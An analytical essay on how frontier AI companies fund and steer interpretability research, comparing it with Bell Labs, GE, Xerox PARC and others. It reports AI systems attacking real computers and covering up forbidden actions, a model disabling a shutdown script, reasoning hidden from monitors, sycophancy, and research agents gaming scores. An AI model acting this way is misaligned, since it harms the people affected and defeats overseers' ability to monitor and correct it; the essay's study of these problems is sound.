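OpenAI's managers became more interested in interpretability after the company's AI caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how this had happened, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that Anthropic had helped to fund. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

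OpenAI and Goodfire also discussed a partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Besides investigating accidents, Goodfire plans to use interpretability to steer a model's training, an approach it describes in *intentional design*. Developers now mostly adjust the training process and see what comes out. A company that could steer training well might build better and safer products, which helps to explain the price. However, we can't infer what interpretability is worth from the talks, since a company dealing with a security crisis may be willing to pay more than usual.

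On 16 November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire, which gives the start-up a reason to stay on good terms with it, so Goodfire needs such rules more than most assessors do.

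### Anthropic turns to present problems

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been ambitious interpretability, the full understanding of a model's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team had moved substantially toward research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had also begun to study how models think at other levels of detail, rather than always starting from the smallest parts.

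One reason was that models' written reasoning was becoming a poorer guide to what they were doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers need ways to monitor the activations directly.

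This also exposes a weakness in the pragmatists' advice to start with the simplest method. Google DeepMind's team could explain the shutdown experiment by reading what Gemini had written. A later model might disable the script without writing anything useful about why, and researchers would then need tools to examine its internals.

Lindsey's other reason was a growing number of real incidents. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team helps investigate such cases, including one that arose during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The team asks what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act as it did.

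The team still does some basic science, studying how models think and how they generalise, meaning how what they learn in training carries over to new situations. This research has a practical purpose, because Anthropic wants to predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour later. It is closer to Langmuir's work on blackened light bulbs than to the team's earlier goal of a complete map of a model.

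The team also introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026, a way to read the concepts a model is using partway through its computation. It estimates how small changes in the activations at that point would affect what the model later writes, and averages these effects over many pieces of text. Some pieces add a lot of noise. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that sorts the activations into groups and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. In the researchers' tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate reasoning steps that a model doesn't write out. Such a tool is equally useful for basic science and monitoring.

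### Who pays, who chooses and who benefits

Each team depends on its parent company for salaries and, above all, for computing power and access to the best models. None of the three companies discloses what its interpretability team costs or how many people currently work on it. Anthropic had filed for a share offering by late October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Such a filing has to give total spending on research and development, but not spending on each research team. Anthropic also reports how it allocates computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but outsiders would need a figure for each team to know whether interpretability's share was growing or shrinking.

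Only a few rough numbers are available. Lindsey's group, one part of Anthropic's interpretability team, had five people in December 2025. Eight people signed Google DeepMind's post that month. In late 2026 Anthropic's *Research* page listed 232 posts in seven areas, including 35 on interpretability and 50 on alignment, though post counts are a poor guide to staff or money. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

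The researchers seem to have had considerable freedom to choose their problems. Nanda and colleagues write that they have a lot of autonomy, and Lindsey presents the new priorities as his team's own. At Anthropic, the founders' early decision to make interpretability central probably protected the work for several years. OpenAI made a public promise to its Superalignment team, but the team still had to compete with other groups for chips.

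Anthropic's team now has the clearest internal customers. Colleagues who test models before release needed its help with Sonnet 4.5, and those who investigate incidents need its help to find the causes. Google DeepMind's researchers have studied records of Gemini 3's training and can supply probes that detect misuse using little compute. OpenAI urgently needed such work in the summer of 2026 and looked outside the company for at least part of it.

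Much of the benefit of a team's research goes to others. Google DeepMind's team built on Anthropic's research on autoencoders and learned from its work on test awareness. The researchers who improved the Jacobian lens released their code for anyone to use. Biologists have gained too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reviews a study in which outside researchers applied sparse autoencoders to a protein model. One feature that responded to a pattern found in certain enzymes also responded to a protein whose entry in a standard database did not mention the pattern. A second database confirmed that the protein had it, so the feature had led the researchers to an omission in the first.

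Spillovers to rivals are less of a drawback for this research than for most. If a competitor uses Anthropic's methods to prevent a serious accident, Anthropic also benefits, because an accident at one company could bring new restrictions on all of them. It would not benefit in this way if a competitor used its methods to make models more capable or cheaper to train. As interpretability becomes useful for training, companies will have more reason to keep it to themselves.

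### Commercial pressure, safety need or scientific disappointment

One of the main reasons Google DeepMind's team gave for its change was that ambitious work had made less progress than its members had hoped. Newer models also offered better problems to study. Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team denied that it was trying to prove itself useful to Google, and pointed out that people outside AI companies had recommended a similar approach. Employees would find it hard to say anything else in public, and Google was tying its research more closely to products at the time. But the autoencoder results alone are a good reason for the change, and they came from experiments that other researchers could repeat.

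Commercial pressure is most plausible in the case of the Superalignment team. Leike, its former leader, complained about products and computing power, and OpenAI did not say the science had failed. He had just resigned after a disagreement with the company's leaders, so his account is one-sided, but it fits the report that the team never got its promised share of computing power. The later talks with Goodfire began with security breaches, which were dangerous to the public and very bad for business.

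Anthropic's stated reason for interpretability research is safety, and concern about safety can shorten a research team's horizon more than ordinary financial discounting would. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that a dangerous model arrives before researchers are ready for it. A method that takes 18 months then has about a 72 per cent chance of being ready in time, and one that takes ten years has about an 11 per cent chance. By comparison, at the 10 per cent discount rate used for ordinary investments, a result keeps about 87 per cent of its value if it takes 18 months and 39 per cent if it takes ten years.

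The incidents and the decline in readable reasoning are specific problems that make near-term work more valuable. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its customers will not want a model that attacks strangers' computers. There is no public evidence that investors or product managers asked for the change, and they would have had little need to, since the safety problems Lindsey describes are also problems with the product. Safety and commercial motives would favour different decisions about the study of generalisation, which may take years to improve either safety or the product. A company under financial strain could cut that research without any immediate effect on what it sells.

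## How far the laboratories' record applies to interpretability

Long-term interpretability research is easy to cut, because a company that drops it can sell the same product the next day. Managers at Bell Labs, DuPont and Meta all cut long-term research. Their decisions are a guide to possible cuts at Anthropic or Google DeepMind only if the interpretability teams there depend on similar funding, users and amounts of time.

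### The cases side by side

| Laboratory | Source of money | Internal customer | Share of benefit kept | Time allowed | How managers judged success | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE, from 1900 | Company funds | Lamp business | High, through patents | Several years | Products that defended GE's markets | Business units controlled project money from 1986; corporate funds returned after 2001 |
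| DuPont, from 1927 | Grant from the executive committee | Fibre and rubber businesses | High for nylon, lower later | About a decade | Prestige and hiring, later "new nylons" | More rivals, few big successes; reorganised in 2016 |
| Bell Labs to 1984 | Levy on telephone revenue | Network and Western Electric | High inside the network, low outside | Decades | Large-scale use in the network | Break-up of AT&T |
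| Bell Labs after 1984 | Long-distance, then equipment sales | Business units | Lower | Mostly a few years | Relevance to the company | Telecoms crash; smaller laboratory survives |
| Xerox PARC | Copier profits | Printing division only | High for the printer, low for the rest | About ten years at first | Colleagues' opinion, later clients' | Departures in the 1980s; donated in 2023 |
| IBM | Headquarters, later shared with divisions | Product divisions | High while mainframes dominated | Mixed | A "story" about future use | Cut in 1992–93; continues |
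| RCA | Patent royalties | Weak | High for licensed patents | About two decades for the VideoDisc | Royalties and its own technology | VideoDisc losses; sale of RCA |
| Meta's FAIR | Advertising profits | Weak until 2023 | Low, since it published openly | About a decade | Papers, later products | Rivals and scarce chips |
| Interpretability teams | Parent company's money and chips | Model testers and incident investigators | Low for safety, higher for better training | From months to about ten years | Usefulness on safety problems | Continue, with a nearer-term aim |

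The closest match for the interpretability teams is probably GE in 1909. GE was already selling bulbs with faults that nobody understood, it had strong rivals, and it employed a few scientists with time to investigate a puzzle. But unlike GE, which could patent a better bulb, an AI company cannot charge the public for reducing the risk of disaster.

Bell Labs is a poorer match. In Physics Today's *Nobel Prize recalls bygone era of big industry science* (2009), Michael Lubell of the American Physical Society attributed the great laboratories' success to parent companies that were monopolies or nearly so, did their research in-house from beginning to end, and worked in a country with most of the world's money and scientists. Frontier AI companies train, sell and study their models in-house and have much of their field's money and talent, but none has a monopoly on AI models. Google comes closest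 to Lubell's description because it can fund AI research from what Noahpinion, in *The dream of bringing back Bell Labs*, calls a quasi-monopoly in search advertising.

### Survivorship bias

People mostly learn about industrial research from laboratories famous enough for historians to have studied them. This can lead to survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing lessons only from cases that succeeded or lasted. If a company let its chemists choose their own research in 1927 and gained nothing from it, there is probably no book about the attempt.

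Suppose 100 companies let their scientists choose their own problems, another 100 kept theirs on product work, and five in each group made a famous discovery. Freedom made no difference, but someone who reads only the histories of the five successful laboratories that had it will conclude that it caused the discoveries. To see the mistake, the reader would need to know about the other 195 companies.

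In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts encourages his colleagues with a similarly selected list of fields that people once considered obscure: theoretical physics, number theory, information theory and neural networks. Every field on the list later became important, so the list cannot show how often obscure research becomes important.

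Arora and colleagues reduce the problem by using company records that include thousands of ordinary firms. But their main data begin in 1980, after most of these laboratories' best years. Noahpinion finds that nobody, including Bell Labs' own scientists, has ever conclusively established how much of the laboratory's success was luck.

The record's bias toward famous laboratories makes basic research look more likely to pay off than it was. It probably also makes corporate support look more durable than it was, because most of these laboratories lost funding or freedom even though they had the best results to show their parent companies. The record is therefore better evidence that corporate support fades than that the research will repay it.

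Prizes are also a poor guide to a laboratory's present state. Two of the three winners of the 2009 Nobel Prize in Physics won for work they did at Bell Labs in 1969. Philip Anderson, an earlier winner from the same laboratory, told Physics Today that the committee was "reaching pretty far back for those".

### The argument for a protected share

An advocate of long-term interpretability could argue from three premises:

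1. Near-term demands crowd out long-term work.
2. Some of the understanding that safety requires comes only from long-term work.
3. Outsiders cannot do this work instead.

If all three are true, a company that wants safe models should reserve some money and computing power that near-term users cannot claim.

The older cases are good evidence for the premise that commercial work crowds out long-term research. When GE made its scientists raise all their project funding from business units, their work became so short-term that a new chief executive restored corporate funding. At Meta, long-term research and product models needed the same chips, and former staff said the product teams got more of them.

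The best objection to the claim that research teams need protection is that Langmuir and Bardeen both did important basic research on products that did not work. A team that investigates real incidents might also find good scientific questions without any protection. But Langmuir's and Bardeen's managers gave them time to go beyond the immediate fault, and a company whose researchers start from an urgent problem still has to let them continue after the urgency has passed.

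It is much harder to show that safety requires the kind of understanding that only long-term work can provide. Potts gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the fault from the model's behaviour and found its causes by informal analysis. OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanism inside the model to do any of this.

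If Potts's livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would spend heavily on hostile testing in the near term but still invest seriously in interpretability for the long term. He expects behavioural tests to fail eventually, as models face higher stakes and more adversaries. Lindsey has a similar worry about models that do not write down their reasoning. These are good reasons to study models' internals, but they do not show that the study must take ten years. Anthropic's method for suppressing test awareness needed one pair of prompts. This premise is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is the weakest part of the argument.

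Outsiders took over much of corporate science after 1980, so if they could not do the same with interpretability, there must be a specific reason. Moller suggests in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* that the reason is access. Researchers who want to study a model's mechanisms need its internal numbers, which in most important cases only the developer has. Researchers who lack these numbers tend to abandon the questions that require them.

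However, outsiders can download and study many capable models. Gao's team did its most ambitious work on small, specially trained networks, which a well-funded university could probably train too. But outsiders cannot learn from a downloaded model why Claude attacked a stranger's computer. They can therefore replace a company's team in developing general methods, but not in studying its newest models unless the company gives them access. Google DeepMind's team already applies a similar test to itself. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing problems by comparative advantage, meaning what the team can do better than other people.

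The argument therefore supports reserving a small share of an interpretability team's resources for work that needs both private models and more time than a safety deadline allows. The cases give only a rough idea of how small that share should be. IBM limited science unrelated to its products to 3 per cent of research spending, while 3M and Corning encouraged scientists to spend 10 or 15 per cent of their time on unapproved projects.

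### Rivals and shared safety

AT&T could recover research costs through telephone bills, but a frontier AI company has to pay for interpretability out of sales or investors' money while its rivals spend their money on better models. In this respect the AI company resembles Lucent, whose research budget fell by two thirds when its customers stopped buying equipment.

Safety also benefits everyone, so it is hard for a company to justify paying for it alone but easier to justify sharing the cost. Suppose a safety project costs 10 million dollars and four companies each receive 5 per cent of the benefit. For one company paying alone to break even, the total benefit must have a present value of 200 million dollars. If the four split the cost equally, each pays 2.5 million and a total benefit of 50 million is enough.

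The telephone companies that owned Bellcore stopped sharing research as they came to compete with each other. But a lower risk of disaster remains valuable to an AI company even when its rivals' risk falls too, which suggests that AI companies could share safety research for longer than the telephone companies shared their research.

Each company would still be tempted to let the others pay. If the project is worth 100 million dollars, each of the four gains 2.5 million after paying its share. A company that withdraws while the other three continue gains the full 5 million. The other three then pay 3.3 million each but still gain more than they spend, so they may well continue without it. Sharing would probably need a contract, or a government or large customer that insisted on it.

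### Models that change every few months

Telephone cables stayed in use for decades, so a discovery about their covering stayed useful for decades too. But AI companies replace their best models every few months. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and 80 per cent of what researchers know about one model is still true of the next. After two years 41 per cent is left, and after five years 11 per cent. If 98 per cent of their knowledge about neural networks in general carries over at each change, 82 per cent is left after five years.

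The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why rapid replacement of models weakens the case for only some basic research. A detailed map of one model, which is close to what Anthropic's team had once hoped to make, becomes less worthwhile. General findings, and methods that researchers can easily rerun on each new model, become more attractive.

### The break-even calculation with five years left

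The original calculation allowed 15 years for research to pay off. Suppose instead that today's interpretability research is useful only until the end of the fifth year, perhaps because AI systems will differ too much from current ones by then. A project again costs 10 million dollars at the start, the company keeps 20 per cent of the benefit, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Once finished, the research produces the same benefit at the end of every remaining year.

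A project that takes one year produces benefits at the end of years two, three, four and five. One dollar at the end of each of those years is worth 1.1⁻² + 1.1⁻³ + 1.1⁻⁴ + 1.1⁻⁵, or about 2.88 dollars, today. The project must therefore produce 10 ÷ (0.2 × 2.88), or about 17 million dollars, each year.

| Length of research | Years of use left | Benefit needed in each year | Total benefit needed |
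|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 17 million | 69 million |
| 2 years | 3 | 24 million | 73 million |
| 3 years | 2 | 38 million | 77 million |
| 4 years | 1 | 81 million | 81 million |
| 5 years or more | 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

All these totals are well below the $209 million that the same company needed from a 15-year project. A short horizon makes quick research easier to justify than anything in the older record, because discounting reduces the value of its benefit very little. But the project must deliver that benefit within a few years, and even good research is worth nothing if it takes longer.

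Nobody knows whether the useful period is five years. If there is a one-in-four chance that a result will still matter after 15 years, the potential benefit of a 15-year project must be four times the original figure, or about $835 million. Research that prevented a disaster could easily be worth more. So it could make sense for a company to fund a little slow research, even if it expects most of the results to come too late.

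### Research by AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran AI agents as researchers for roughly 4 dollars an hour each, a rate at which none of the older laboratories could hire a researcher. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to attempts to get around safeguards. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, while reading what the other agents had found.

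The agents reduced all ten faults, and their leading methods also worked on a test they had never seen. For seven of the faults, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety offered 30 ideas. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was uneven because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have been lucky. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score, and excluded those attempts. Still, five agents working for 48 hours cost only about 960 dollars, not counting the chips that trained the models, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost 1,200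 dollars.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent for alignment on the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, so the method is not limited to small models.

Cheap agents could help long-term research by taking over the measurable tasks that now occupy people. They could also displace it, because every experiment they run needs chips. The managers who allocate the chips determine which happens.

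The agents also depended on earlier science. To correct one fault, they used an interpretability finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' review of earlier research on sycophancy, the share of that fault the agents corrected fell from 29 to 21 per cent, although this comparison rests on single runs. The agents also stayed close to what they read, and 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. Google's researchers had worried about this weakness of hill-climbing in 2012.

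Current models are worse at deciding what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. On so small a test, almost all the models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that people had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that the models used little computing, so both might do better with more effort.

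*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a larger test in which six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The models often chose topics that researchers went on to publish about in 2026, but they rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared. This gives some support to using matches with human papers as a measure of good judgement, although a great idea might match none of them.

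Automation may also make mistakes harder to notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect. A company would then be confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues' tasks had scores that could expose a bad method, but much of long-term interpretability has no such score. For now, this favours spending scarce human time on questions that are hard to measure.

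### A levy, joint programmes and open publication

No company has published a test of different funding arrangements for interpretability, so any judgement about them is an inference from the older cases.

A corporate levy would copy the Bell System's charge on telephone revenue. At the same rate, about 0.3 per cent, a company with sales of 20 billion dollars would provide 60 million a year. An AI company would also have to set aside computing power, in an amount that grew with its total. AT&T's levy lasted until the company lost its local monopolies, but an AI company's could end much sooner, because the executives who create it can cancel it or fail to deliver the promised resources, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Superalignment team. Publishing the amount delivered each year would at least make it harder to cut the levy unnoticed.

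The levy should probably fund a team for several years and let its researchers choose their projects. In *TASTE*, the human researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussing the proposals. If experts disagree that much, a committee that ranks projects, as Lucent's managers did in 2002, may do little better than choosing at random. But RCA's laboratory shows the risk of complete independence, because it used its freedom to promote its own technology.

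IBM's joint programmes are the precedent for sharing projects with safety teams. The interpretability team and the people who test models or investigate incidents would each supply half of a project's staff and computing power. This might be the easiest arrangement to keep, because it needs no monopoly and the partners get something useful every year. It can fail if both partners trust the same declining technology, as happened with IBM's mainframe chips. Safety and interpretability teams might come to trust one monitoring method that stops working on later models. GE's experience is the best argument for leaving the interpretability team its own half of the staff and computing power.

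Open publication helped Google and Meta hire scientists, and it lets outsiders find mistakes. It also gave Google's rivals the transformer, and Google later restricted what its researchers could publish. Companies could come to restrict interpretability papers too. Potts answers critics who call the field useless by listing discoveries that led to better models. One was the induction head, a part of a transformer that continues patterns from earlier in a text. Its discovery helped researchers improve a competing kind of network. Such discoveries help an interpretability team defend its budget, but they also give its company a reason to keep later papers private.

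A company could promise in advance to publish certain results, such as methods for detecting deception, and keep the right to withhold those that mainly improve performance. Some results would fit both categories, so managers could still argue over whether to publish them.

### Outside money and "Bell Labs X"

Charles Duke, a former Xerox executive, told Physics Today in 2009 that future research would need "collaborations across company lines and across country lines". Bellcore had already tried collaboration across company lines and lost its owners when their interests diverged. A tax-funded institute like the one Noll proposed would have steadier funding, but without frontier models of its own it would have trouble learning which questions mattered.

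*Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* (Tsao, 2025) proposes putting publicly funded laboratories inside companies. About ten companies would each host a "Bell Labs X" with a budget of $120 million a year, of which the host would pay $20 million and government agencies or charities the rest. Leaders would be free to choose their subjects and staff. After perhaps ten years, evaluators would compare what the laboratories had contributed to public science, ignoring any profit to their hosts, and renew only the best seven or eight.

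With the subsidy, a host that keeps 20 per cent of the benefit would pay a sixth of the cost and need about 35 million dollars from the 15-year project instead of 209 million. Evaluators would also be judging finished work, which should be easier than choosing between proposals. An interpretability laboratory inside a frontier company would be close to the models and to the people who test them.

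Tsao is less convincing about why Bell Labs shared its discoveries. He writes that AT&T, as a monopoly, "could be altruistic with respect to its research". But AT&T licensed the transistor while the government was suing it, and it gave up its older patents to settle the case. A funder should therefore write the right to publish and a guaranteed amount of computing power into the contract. Otherwise the host could accept the money and still decide which experiments the team could run.

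Ten years between reviews is also too long if the useful period may be five years. Reviews every three years would fit AI better, but they would bring back the pressure for quick results that the scheme is meant to remove. Taxpayers might also object that the host companies are rich enough to pay for the work themselves. The proposal makes most sense for research that a company would clearly not fund alone, but a funder would find it hard to verify that the company wouldn't.

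### Outside researchers and a company's view of its own product

Money alone cannot solve the conflict of interest that Moller describes. The people who know most about a company's model usually work for the company that sells it, so they have a reason to show that it can be understood and controlled. When Anthropic published research on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, the page had a button at the top for trying Claude. Moller is concerned that bias enters through the choice of questions and through what a company emphasises, but does not accuse the researchers of faking anything.

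Moller names no result that turned out to be wrong, and some published work has been unflattering, such as Anthropic's findings on test awareness and Google DeepMind's on its own autoencoders. But readers can judge only what a company releases. If Google DeepMind has held back unflattering results, as some of its staff told the Financial Times, the published record will look more balanced than the research was.

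Letting outside researchers study the models would address both the bias and the shortage of access. Bell's transistor licences are an encouraging precedent, since outsiders who got both the patents and the teaching built on the technology quickly. But competitors made little use of Bell's free patents for telephone equipment, because they still had no buyers. Outside interpretability researchers could likewise make little use of a company's published methods if it did not let them use its best models.

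Access can also fail because the company decides who gets in, what they may examine and when they may publish. It may even try to buy an outside group. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire before making it an official assessor. Outside researchers would be a better check on a company if somebody else paid them and they could publish bad results without the company's permission.
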